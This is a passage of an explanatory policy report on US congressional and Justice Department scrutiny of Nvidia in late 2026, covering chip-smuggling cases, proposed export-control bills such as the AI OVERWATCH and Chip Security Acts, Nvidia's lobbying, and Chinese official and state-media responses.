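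Prosecutors' subpoenas to Nvidia fit this reading. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters on 1 December that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Bloomberg, which broke the story, said prosecutors wanted information on Super Micro products and Megaspeed. ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) confirmed through its own sources the subpoenas and Nvidia's status as a witness, and noted that prosecutors often subpoena companies in this way. Nvidia said it cooperates with all government requests for information.

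Prosecutors could stop treating Nvidia as only a witness if they find reason to in the documents. ABC's sources said on 2 December that Nvidia had received the subpoenas "in recent weeks", so prosecutors were still collecting evidence from the company around the time Trump declared its chief executive exonerated.

### Which smuggling cases have prosecutors brought?

The criminal cases and investigations that matter most here are at very different stages:

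| Case | Allegation or offence | Stage on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | Smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | **Convicted:** both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Three men tied to Super Micro | Smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China | **Charged** in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Possible violations of export law | **Under investigation** |
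| Alice Huang | Possible foreign-agent violations | **Under investigation** |

The Super Micro case is by far the largest to have reached court. Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and one of the three men charged is a co-founder. Reuters reported that he was photographed near Huang at an Nvidia conference shortly before the charges, but a photograph with a major supplier at a trade event proves very little. Super Micro says it is cooperating with law enforcement.

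Super Micro also says Megaspeed has never been its customer. If that is true and both sets of suspicions are correct, smugglers had at least two separate routes to China. Nvidia would then find it harder to treat Megaspeed as an isolated case.

The Hao Global case is smaller but has produced guilty pleas. According to the Justice Department, the owner, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. The department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The two announcements don't conflict legally, because Hsu had no licence. But prosecutors were treating H200s in China as a security threat on the day the president approved sending more of them, so it's understandable that Congress wants to examine the policy as well as the crimes.

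Blanche presents Nvidia as a victim of these schemes. He said on NBC that companies "have to lie to Nvidia" to get servers to China, using false paperwork and staged photographs. He may well be right, but lawmakers can still ask why Nvidia believed the lies, especially from a customer as big as Megaspeed. Reuters reported on 1 December that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by the export controls.

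### How do the criminal investigations help and hinder Congress?

Prosecutors can get evidence that a committee can't. They can search premises with a warrant and offer a suspect a lighter sentence in return for testimony against others. If they bring charges, much of what they found becomes public in the indictment and at trial. A Megaspeed trial could show where the chips went, which neither of Nvidia's witnesses has been able to tell the House.

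The subpoenas may help Congress sooner than that, because Nvidia now has to find the relevant records for the prosecutors and a committee could ask for copies. Federal prosecutors usually gather documents through a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring charges. The secrecy rule binds the prosecutors and jurors but generally not the witnesses, so it would not stop Nvidia from giving its own records to Congress.

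The Justice Department rarely gives Congress material from an open case, partly because of grand jury secrecy and partly because a leak could warn suspects. Blanche has already used the investigations as a reason to say little. Asked on CBS whether Huang was the victim of a Chinese intelligence operation and whether FBI counterintelligence had debriefed him, Blanche said he could not discuss any investigations that might be under way (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). At a press conference on 24 November, he repeatedly declined to explain how the administration had decided that Huang was not a security threat.

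Witnesses also become more careful when prosecutors may read what they say. This might explain some of the times Huang said he could not remember. Nvidia employees who handled the Megaspeed account may be even more careful and refuse to answer.

If a witness refuses to testify on Fifth Amendment grounds, a committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to seek a court order granting him immunity. The witness must then testify, but prosecutors can't use his testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against him. This can ruin a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal. An appeals court set aside his convictions three years later because his testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The Nvidia committees should therefore probably start with documents and people unlikely to be charged, and offer immunity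 only as a last resort.

A pardon from Trump would protect Huang from federal prosecution for the offences it covered, but it would also make it harder for him to refuse to answer questions about them. Vance has said that he had seen no evidence of criminal conduct and that Huang therefore does not need a pardon.

### What does a lack of criminal evidence leave open?

If Blanche's assessment holds, neither Huang nor Nvidia will face charges over the smuggling. Most of the committees' questions would remain, because they are also examining how well Nvidia complied with the export controls and whether the rules are good enough.

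To convict a company of export violations, prosecutors have to prove that it broke the rules willfully, whereas Commerce can impose civil penalties without showing intent. A company could also run weak checks without breaking any rule, which would be an argument for stricter rules. Blanche called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen", meaning that it gives the government information when needed and has an export compliance programme. Having a programme is a low bar, and Blanche himself said that Nvidia should evaluate whether its controls are sufficient and that Commerce should keep looking at the question.

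The FBI had given Nvidia's leadership at least two briefings on Chinese espionage tactics, a law enforcement official told Reuters. It is unclear whether Jensen Huang attended or whether anyone mentioned Alice Huang, so the briefings don't contradict his statement that nobody had warned him about her. But he testified that the affair lasted until early 2026, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Although continuing it may have been legal, lawmakers can reasonably think it showed terrible judgement in someone with a security clearance.

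Some Republicans don't think Huang told Congress the truth. Senator Jim Banks sees a "good chance" that Huang lied to the Senate and pointed to "inconsistencies" in his testimony (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, said Huang was not credible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes*). The smuggling investigations that Blanche relied on in November began long before Huang testified, so they could not have cleared him of lying to Congress.

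Nvidia is still investigating whether Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to any breach of US law, and it has delayed filing its quarterly results with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the meantime. The board rehired him before the investigation was finished. A committee could ask for the findings, although Nvidia might argue that its lawyers' work is confidential.

Blanche's assessment also covers only Nvidia and its staff. It does not address why officials took so long to blacklist Megaspeed, or whether they were right to license so many chip sales to China. A licensed sale is legal even if approving it was a bad idea, so Congress can't leave the licensing question to prosecutors.

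## Could the scrutiny lead to new laws on chip exports?

The scrutiny will probably lead to new laws on chip exports, perhaps before the end of 2026. On 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Tim Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 7 December, the Senate had not passed the package.

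Lawmakers wrote all three bills before the Alice Huang scandal, which has mostly given the bills momentum. The bills would make smuggling and remote access harder, but they leave enforcement to the Commerce Department, and a president could usually still license H200 sales to China.

### Which bills are live?

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the US military. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach other proposals to it. The three chip bills joined the Senate's version in July as part of a package of agreed changes (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Scott first backed them publicly on the day of the hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

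The table covers two of those three bills and three related proposals.

| Bill and main sponsors | What it would do | Problem it addresses | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI OVERWATCH Act** (Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren; Brian Mast in the House) | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, let Congress review licences for weaker chips, and restrict remote access | Licensed sales to China; remote access | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
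| **Chip Security Act** (Tom Cotton; Bill Foster and others in the House) | Make Commerce require a way to check where exported chips are | Resale through third countries | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
| **Remote Access Security Act** (Mike Lawler) | Let Commerce control the use of restricted chips over a network | Remote access | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| **Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act** | Speed up decisions on the Entity List | Suspicious end users | Approved by House Foreign Affairs on 22 April 2026 |
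| **GAIN AI Act** (Jim Banks) | Make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China | Licensed sales to China | Dropped from the previous defence bill |

The third bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing provision, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright.

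The GAIN AI Act is no longer pending. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as an amendment to that year's defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Congress dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Banks's office says the administration put the act's core principles into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

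The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act is the least prominent of the five, but it comes closest to addressing the complaint about Megaspeed. Congress Docket's *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026) describes its purpose as "expedited consideration" of changes to the Entity List. A faster timetable would have helped if a Commerce official delayed a proposal to list Megaspeed, but not if no department ever proposed it.

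### What would the AI OVERWATCH Act change?

The ban on Blackwell-class chips would put the administration's existing policy into law, so officials could not reverse it without going back to Congress. An earlier version of the ban would have lasted two years, but the bill's supporters accepted 18 months. If that period starts when the president signs the bill in December, the ban would expire around June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office.

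Commerce could still license exports of weaker chips such as the H200, but it would first have to certify to Congress that the exports met certain conditions (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). They must not reduce American supply, break existing rules on end users or make it easier for unauthorised parties to use the chips remotely. Commerce also could not issue blanket approvals. These conditions respond fairly directly to the complaint that some approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses, since an official would have to vouch for the exports.

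The bill would require Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Congress has already passed another bill requiring annual reports on some licence decisions, according to Baker McKenzie's *US President Set to Sign Export Control Transparency Act into Law*. Unlike annual reports, which mostly arrive after the chips have shipped, a 30-day notice would give lawmakers a chance to object beforehand.

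The House version would give Congress only a small chance of blocking a chip sale. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that it copies the law on arms sales, which lets Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto that resolution, so lawmakers need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wants. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has blocked one.

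Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that most of Congress's influence over arms sales is informal. The State Department tells the committees about a sale weeks in advance, and if a chair or ranking member objects, the department generally waits. This works only if both sides cooperate. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a committee's objection and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. It may be no more willing to wait for the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which would receive the chip notices under the House version and will have Democratic chairs from January.

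The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January 2026 was much tougher. It would have cancelled every existing licence for the covered chips and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a national AI strategy. It would also have banned some chips weaker than Blackwell if they first went on sale after 1 January 2026, to stop Nvidia from designing chips just below the limit, as it did with the H20. Banks's office mentions neither the cancellation nor the ban on weaker chips in its summary of the Senate version. If the final text omits both, Nvidia keeps its licences and can more easily design new chips for China.

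### Would the Chip Security Act stop smuggling?

The Chip Security Act would make smuggling riskier, but a lot depends on choices the bill leaves to Commerce. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that House Foreign Affairs approved in March. That version would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably tell whether someone had diverted them. The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location or a periodic inspection of the buyer's site.

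Rehman, who says she has no legal background, rightly points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic" but does not say they must be unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date can bring servers back for the day or borrow some that look right. Location software is harder to fool in this way because it can check at any time, though a smuggler might tamper with it or keep the chip offline.

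The one-year deadline is also generous. A law signed in December 2026 would let Commerce wait until December 2027, and the department took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it.

Chipmakers opposed the bill, though apparently not mainly on technical grounds. Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the bill, that the tracking the bill requires was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia announced its own tracking software for some foreign customers, so it would now struggle to argue that tracking can't be done.

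### A worked example: a server in Malaysia

In a hypothetical case, a Taiwanese company builds a server with Blackwell chips and lawfully sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre rents the server to an AI developer in Beijing, then secretly ships it to China a year later.

| Step | What happens | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sale | The data centre buys the server | Existing rules, but only if the buyer belongs to a Chinese company |
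| 2. Installation | The server goes where the paperwork says | Nothing, because there is nothing wrong yet |
| 3. Rental | The Beijing developer uses it over a network | The remote-access language in the AI OVERWATCH Act, or a rule under the Remote Access Security Act |
| 4. Diversion | The data centre ships it to China | The Chip Security Act, if a location check or an inspection finds it gone |
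| 5. Next order | The data centre tries to buy more servers | The Entity List, perhaps sooner under the Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act |

The first step, selling the chips to the Malaysian data centre, already depends on who owns the data centre. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance meant to stop companies sending the most advanced chips to Chinese firms' overseas units, as Alper (2026) reported for Reuters. Warren and Andy Kim complained that the administration might have allowed such sales for a year and a half by failing to update its rules. The guidance would stop the sale if the data centre were a subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not if it were an independent business with a Chinese customer.

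The rental is the hardest step to police. The Chip Security Act can't catch it because the server hasn't moved. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed language in the AI OVERWATCH Act aimed at Chinese companies that use chips this way, but enforcing it would require discovering that the customer is Chinese. The developer could rent through a company registered in Singapore, and the data centre might not ask who was behind it. So Commerce would need to make data centres identify their customers and keep records that inspectors can read.

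Commerce would also need a way to punish a Malaysian company that refused to comply. The best threat is probably the Entity List, since a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon struggle to compete. The remote-access rules would therefore work much better if Commerce were quick to blacklist companies that broke them.

### What could Commerce do without a new law?

Commerce could do quite a lot without waiting for Congress. For example, it could agree to Banks and Warren's March 2026 request to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and South-East Asia. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026), they wrote that officials could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome".

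Warren has also asked BIS to close a gap in the rules for foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which make chips for other companies. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) described in July, she argued that when the administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule, it also removed the licence requirement that kept foundries from making advanced chips for unknown intermediaries. She said Huawei had used the same gap to obtain millions of AI chips. Tracking Nvidia's servers would not close this gap, because the chips need not be Nvidia's.

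New laws would therefore matter most where Commerce has the power to act but doesn't want to. Congress can set deadlines and require certificates, but if officials miss the deadlines or sign the certificates carelessly, lawmakers will again have to rely on hearings and subpoenas.

### Could Congress take export controls away from Lutnick?

Mollman reports that lawmakers have raised the idea of stripping Howard Lutnick of his export-control authority, but no bill or sponsor has been publicly named. To do so, Congress would have to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for the Commerce Department's export controls, and Trump could veto the change.

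Concern about technology reaching China has led Congress to change export law before. The defence law for fiscal year 1999 moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department. As a congressman, Banks introduced a bill to move export controls from Commerce to the Defense Department, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Legislative Update*.

A department without Commerce's mission to promote trade might have blacklisted Megaspeed sooner. Bessent says both State and Defense wanted to. But the H200 sales were Trump's own policy, and he could order a defence secretary to license them just as he could order Lutnick. Moving the licensing staff would also take time, and smugglers could exploit the confusion.

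Senator Chris Van Hollen's threat to withhold money from Commerce is more realistic. The Maryland Democrat is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that drafts the department's budget. He couldn't cut the budget alone, since both chambers have to pass a spending bill and the president has to sign it. But a veto is less useful to the president here than on other bills, because Commerce needs a new law to get its money. Van Hollen could also attach conditions to the money, such as the release of the Megaspeed records.

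A general budget cut could easily backfire. On 29 July Warren wrote to Lutnick about reports that BIS was failing in its mission and had stopped issuing licences on time (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). An agency with those problems needs more inspectors, so Van Hollen would do better to cut funding for Lutnick's own office and protect the money for enforcement.

Some lawmakers have also suggested removing Lutnick. The House can impeach him by a simple majority, but the Senate needs two-thirds to convict, which would require many Republican votes.

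### Are tighter controls a good idea?

Supporters argue that China's AI developers are short of computing power and that the United States should keep it that way. Khawam quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who calls China's lack of advanced chips its "central bottleneck". The January rule on H200s caps sales of each chip to China at half its American sales. Khawam writes that this would still allow China to buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice as many as he says Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

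They also doubt that anyone can enforce the conditions on those licences. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found "significant verification challenges", because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the only sensible policy is to ban all AI chip exports to China.

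Huang's main counter-argument is that blocking Nvidia would hand the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese rivals, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. He has also called worries about military use overblown, according to a New York Times report quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also argued that Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American chips.

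Huang's argument is reasonable for the long run, since a protected market helps Huawei grow. It is weaker for the next year or two, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. The MATCH Act is meant to extend that period by keeping better chipmaking machines out of those factories. The argument hardly applies to the Chip Security Act, which targets sales that are already illegal.

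Opponents also say the AI OVERWATCH Act invades the president's power over foreign affairs. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports only because Congress has let them. That seems right, and no court has struck down the arms-sales procedure the bill copies.

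Khawam worries that a complete ban could outlast the reasons for it, because repealing a law is hard. Cutting the ban to 18 months largely deals with that, though Congress will then have to decide again in 2028.

Public opinion leans towards the supporters. In a Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December, 57 percent wanted strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks rounded this up when he said over 60 percent didn't want to send China the best chips. In the same survey, 64 percent agreed with a vaguer statement about putting military advantage ahead of sales.

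### How has Nvidia lobbied against controls?

Nvidia has lobbied hard, and its lobbying succeeded in 2025. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, then asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia's rough-and-tumble reputation in Washington won't help it with lawmakers* (2026) reports that roughly a dozen lawmakers, aides and policy experts described Nvidia to Reuters as aggressive. People familiar with Tim Teter's visits to Congress said he was known to berate aides working on export controls. Nvidia replied that if any of them felt berated, "they never told us". Sam Hammond, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, said the company tried to intimidate him after he wrote about diversion and that it complained to his boss. An Nvidia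 representative who met him said the company only wanted information so it could investigate.

Huang himself made things worse when he said on a podcast in September 2025 that people who favour a tougher line on China were "not patriotic". Many of those people now sit on the committees questioning him.

The most serious accusation, Mast's claim that Huang and his "paid minions" were behind a campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act, has the least evidence. About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, just before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it in January. Their posts shared phrases, and two had the same typo. This strongly suggests that somebody organised the posts, but the publication that documented them did not identify who paid for them, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

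Chris MacKenzie, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stricter controls, told Reuters that Nvidia's hardball tactics were backfiring and that the company could no longer block bills as it once did. He has an interest in saying so, but Scott's approval of the package supports his claim.

### What should the government expect of Nvidia?

Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) that Congress should decide and state what obligations companies like Nvidia ought to have, as well as asking whether Nvidia followed the existing rules. Earlier strategic technologies often came out of government programmes, but private companies lead in AI, so Washington depends on firms it "neither funds nor directs" while remaining responsible for the security consequences.

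The Megaspeed case shows why clear legal duties would be useful. Brandt cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia gave Commerce an incomplete account of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed. Teter also testified that Nvidia did not automatically tell server makers when it stopped selling to a customer. Congress could require chipmakers to warn both BIS and their server makers when they block a buyer for refusing an inspection. It could also set minimum security rules for executives who deal with sensitive technology, including rules on disclosing foreign contacts. Clear duties would help Nvidia too, since it would know in advance what Congress might later blame it for.

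### What could still stop the bills?

The defence bill also faces opposition unrelated to chips. In July Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its version on 22 July largely along party lines, with only six Democrats in favour, according to MeriTalk. A senator who supports every chip measure could therefore still vote against the bill.

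The chip bills also started from a weaker position in the House. Mast drafted an amendment in June to add chip controls to the House's defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). But *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that three conservative groups were still asking House leaders in late August to ensure the final version included the measures. The leaders of both chambers have since agreed, so the main danger now is a last-minute change to the text, which is how the GAIN AI Act failed.

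Chalfant wrote in August that the White House opposed all three bills. Trump could veto the defence bill over them, but he would be rejecting that year's entire military policy, partly over a ban on Blackwell sales that he already supports. He might care more about the congressional review of licences, since it would open each H200 sale to public debate.

Congress could probably overcome a veto. Talking Points Memo reported in November that support for tighter controls might reach the necessary two-thirds, and the 42 to 2 committee vote also suggests it could. Republicans may be less willing to defy Trump on the floor, but they have done so on the defence bill before. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

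The calendar is a bigger problem. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress ends during that time and he hasn't signed, the bill dies and lawmakers can't override him. This Congress ends on 3 January, so it needs to send Trump the bill by about 22 December to prevent this, and earlier to leave time for an override vote.

If the package fails, the bills die with this Congress and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Warren supports all three and will probably chair Senate Banking by then, so she would have a good chance of getting them through committee. But she would have to wait for another bill that Trump finds hard to veto.

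## How did China react?

China denied the spying allegation and complained about US export controls, but as of 8 December 2026 it had announced no new measure against Nvidia in response to Jensen Huang's testimony. The foreign ministry said very little about the company, but Chinese state media argued that Washington was using the affair as an excuse for wider restrictions, and that these would hurt American firms and speed up China's move to its own chips.

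Chinese state media are right that American lawmakers wanted tighter controls well before the scandal, but they leave out Beijing's own restrictions. In early November, the Chinese government was refusing to let hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips into the mainland.

### What did the foreign ministry say?

Foreign ministry spokespeople answered questions about Nvidia or Huang on at least seven days between 3 November and 4 December. Guo Jiakun rejected the spying allegation on 9 November, according to People's Daily Online's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Chinese business news site 每经网 reported Mao Ning's reply of 12 November in *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026) describes what reporters had asked her. Guo's reply after the Senate hearing is in the ministry's transcript,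 which the Chinese military news site 中国军网 reposted as *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Question | Reply | Left unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Reports that Nvidia was investigating Huang over an affair with a woman whom US officials linked to Chinese intelligence | Guo calls the spy allegation "groundless" and a "smear against China" | Whether Alice Huang had any contact with the intelligence services |
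| 12 November | Whether the allegations could affect a meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump, and US chip restrictions | Mao says the US should stop inventing a spy story as an excuse for a technology blockade. She adds that the two sides are in close contact about the leaders' plans | Whether the affair could affect the meeting, and any of the evidence |
| 4 December | Huang's testimony that the Communist Party threatens US security, his support for selling older chips to China, and whether his remarks would change China's attitude to Nvidia | Guo opposes drawing ideological lines and turning trade and technology into political and security issues | Whether China wants the older chips, and how it will treat Nvidia |

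Guo's 4 December reply was not about smuggling, although some coverage gives that impression. *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026), a Jawa Pos story from Indonesia's Antara news agency, sets his words beside Huang's admission that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Antara quotes the same reply as the transcript, but the Reuters reporter who prompted it had not mentioned smuggling.

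A reporter from the French news agency AFP had asked about diverted chips the day before. Mao replied that she was not familiar with the specifics and that China's position on US chip controls was consistent, according to Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026). In these replies, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that smuggled Nvidia chips reach China.

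Mao gave a similar answer on 12 November about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military. Procurement records show that the university bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that Mao said she was not aware of the case but that the US was stretching the idea of national security too far.

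By 12 November, the ministry had moved from denying the allegation to attacking the motives behind it. But Mao also stressed that Beijing wanted a stable relationship with Washington. Beijing may have wanted to keep the affair from spoiling a summit in Shenzhen the following week, where Xi was expected to host Trump.

The ministry was even more careful about Nvidia's own decisions. Asked on 18 November why the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, Guo said only that Beijing had already set out its position on American chips (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应*, 2026). He declined to comment on Huang's reinstatement six days later (张 and 赵, *黄仁勋恢复英伟达首席执行官身份 外交部：不作评论*, 2026).

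Chinese officials were more direct about the American rules. On 13 November, Mao said that abuse of export controls disrupted global supply chains and served nobody's interests. On 4 December, Guo welcomed a Chinese-sponsored United Nations resolution on the peaceful use of technology and said the vote showed how unpopular a "technology iron curtain" was.

### What did Chinese state media argue?

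Xinhua and Global Times are both state media, and Global Times is a tabloid published by People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The expert opinions both outlets quote are therefore better evidence of the message the party wants to send than of what Chinese AI companies privately think.

Xinhua focused on the spying claim. After the House interview, it wrote that the allegations against Alice Huang "have never been substantiated by concrete evidence" and questioned the credibility of some American news outlets. It correctly reported the FBI's and CIA's doubts, but left out that US officials agree she had contact with people associated with China's main spy agency.

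Xinhua's two-sentence report on the Senate hearing, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026), was also selective. It included Huang's denials but left out his admission about smuggling.

Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, called the scrutiny a "coordinated move" in Global Times. In Chen's account, Washington uses legal compliance as its justification, congressional hearings to build pressure, and then the annual defence bill to make the restrictions permanent. Chen expects later rounds to cover chipmaking equipment, advanced packaging and cloud computing.

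Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that lawmakers were testing Huang's political loyalty and forcing him to "abandon market-based business judgment". He thought other American technology companies would learn to keep quiet.

### Is Washington using the affair as a pretext?

There is some truth in this. Lawmakers wrote the three chip bills in the defence package before the scandal became public, but Tim Scott did not clear them for inclusion until the day of Huang's Senate hearing. The US Commerce Department also tightened its rules during the scandal. According to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), rules announced on 16 November require licences in some cases where data centres abroad rent computing power to companies in China. They also add licence requirements for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia,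 Singapore and Thailand. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the changes undermined market rules.

But the smuggling is real, not a pretext, and it gives Congress a reason to tighten the rules apart from the affair. The defendants in the Hao Global case pleaded guilty a year before news of the affair broke, and the Megaspeed investigation began even earlier. Antara reports that Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after a site visit found empty boxes where computers with Nvidia chips should have been. Tim Teter gave a different reason, the refused inspection.

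The claim of coordination is even weaker, because Congress and the White House have disagreed. The White House opposed the three bills in August, and Trump wants the hearings to end.

On 23 November, Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, on why Nvidia's board had ruled out Huang's return. Xiang blamed the pressure created when the US government made chip exports a national security issue. But the board reinstated Huang the same day, after US officials had vouched for him.

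Ma has a better case on commercial pressure. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported in *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026) that Nvidia gave up H200 sales it was allowed to make, and announced this on the day it set up a committee to oversee national security and export compliance. Colette Kress made the announcement as interim chief executive, while Huang was out of the job. But Huang argued at the Senate hearing for continuing to sell older chips to China, so lawmakers had not forced him to drop his commercial position.

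### What was Beijing's own policy on Nvidia chips?

In late 2026, Chinese companies needed their own government's permission to bring H200s into the mainland. Beijing approved some imports but kept most of the chips out.

China was already wary of Nvidia. In July 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That September, Chinese authorities extended an antitrust investigation of Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which Beijing had approved with conditions. People's Daily Online reported both events. No result of the investigation appears to have been published by 8 December 2026, so it could still put pressure on Nvidia.

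Beijing relaxed its limits on the H200 in July 2026. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total for all buyers might be less than 200,000. Washington, by contrast, had approved sales to China of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Beijing was therefore probably the bigger obstacle to legal H200 sales before Nvidia stopped shipping.

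Beijing was trying to satisfy the conflicting needs of AI developers, who wanted more computing power immediately, and Chinese chipmakers, who wanted customers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that self-sufficiency remained the priority. The Straits Times also mentions cybersecurity concerns.

The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. But James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. This rule would let Chinese companies train models on Nvidia hardware abroad while leaving more room for domestic chips in data centres at home.

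The arrangement does not seem to have worked smoothly. On 6 November, the Russian technology outlet CNews reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were idle in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland (*Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге*, 2026). Chinese companies badly needed the chips, and neither they nor Huawei gained anything from leaving them unused.

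Computing abroad is also becoming less reliable for Chinese companies. The American rules of 16 November could make it harder to rent, and Nvidia had reportedly already told some data centre partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Asked about this on 3 November, Mao called for cooperation on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" terms, according to *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (王, 2026). If Washington closes off rented computing, Beijing will find it more expensive to keep H200s out of the mainland.

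Beijing's limits also weaken David Sacks's argument that selling the chips gives Washington leverage over Chinese AI. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) links the July plan to Beijing's efforts to rely less on foreign chips. The US will struggle to gain much influence through a product that the Chinese government rations to limit that reliance.

### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

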